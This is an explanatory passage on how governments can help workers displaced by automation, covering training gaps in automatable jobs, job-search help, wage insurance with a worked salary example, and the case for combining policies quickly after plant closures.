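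Koster and Brunori (2021), in *What to do when the robots come?*, found that European employees in jobs vulnerable to automation invest relatively little in training, with large differences between countries. According to research reviewed by Košťálová and colleagues, this training gap is widest among men and people with a middle level of education, and it comes largely from a lack of training in computing and soft skills.

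Only 26 per cent of employees in the Cedefop survey had received digital training in the past year. Job requirements had the strongest influence on whether they received it. Employees were also about 4 percentage points more likely to take digital training if they feared that technology could do some or all of their job, and 9 points more likely if their employer regularly reviewed training needs.

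This system works reasonably well for someone who keeps the same job. An assembler at a plant that never modernises has little reason to learn new software, and the employer has little reason to pay for a course. When the plant closes, the assembler has to compete for jobs with people whose plants trained them. Public courses could make up for the missing training, but the survey covers only employees, so it can't show whether they do.

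### Job-search help and wage insurance

Help finding vacancies and writing applications takes little time, so it causes almost no lock-in. It suits people who already have skills that local employers want. The American comparison suggests that it is not enough for everyone, because people who took courses went on to earn more than those who received only this help.

Caseworkers could offer job-search help first and keep courses for people who are still unemployed after several months. This avoids training people who would soon have found a job anyway, but it delays training for those who need it most. The Austrian results support starting earlier for routine workers, at least where caseworkers can predict who will struggle to find work.

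Wage insurance instead pays people who accept a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. Suppose an operator earned €3,000 a month and finds a warehouse job at €2,400. A scheme that covers half the gap adds €300 a month, which makes the job easier to accept and may shorten the search. The United States introduced a pilot scheme in 2002 for older workers who had lost their jobs because of trade, and a permanent one in 2009.

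Wage insurance does nothing for people who receive no job offers, and most of the routine penalty in Germany and Sweden came from time without work. It may also encourage people to settle for less demanding jobs, and doing so led to large and lasting losses among displaced Germans. These objections are weaker for workers near retirement, who have fewer years to benefit from a long course and often take a substantial pay cut when they find work. Unlike early retirement, wage insurance also gives them a reason to keep working.

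Governments can combine these policies. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends combining compensation with help to adjust, and names speed as one of its three main principles. Speed matters particularly after a plant closure, because an operator who waits six months for a place on a three-month course will have been out of work for nine months before applying for jobs that require the training.
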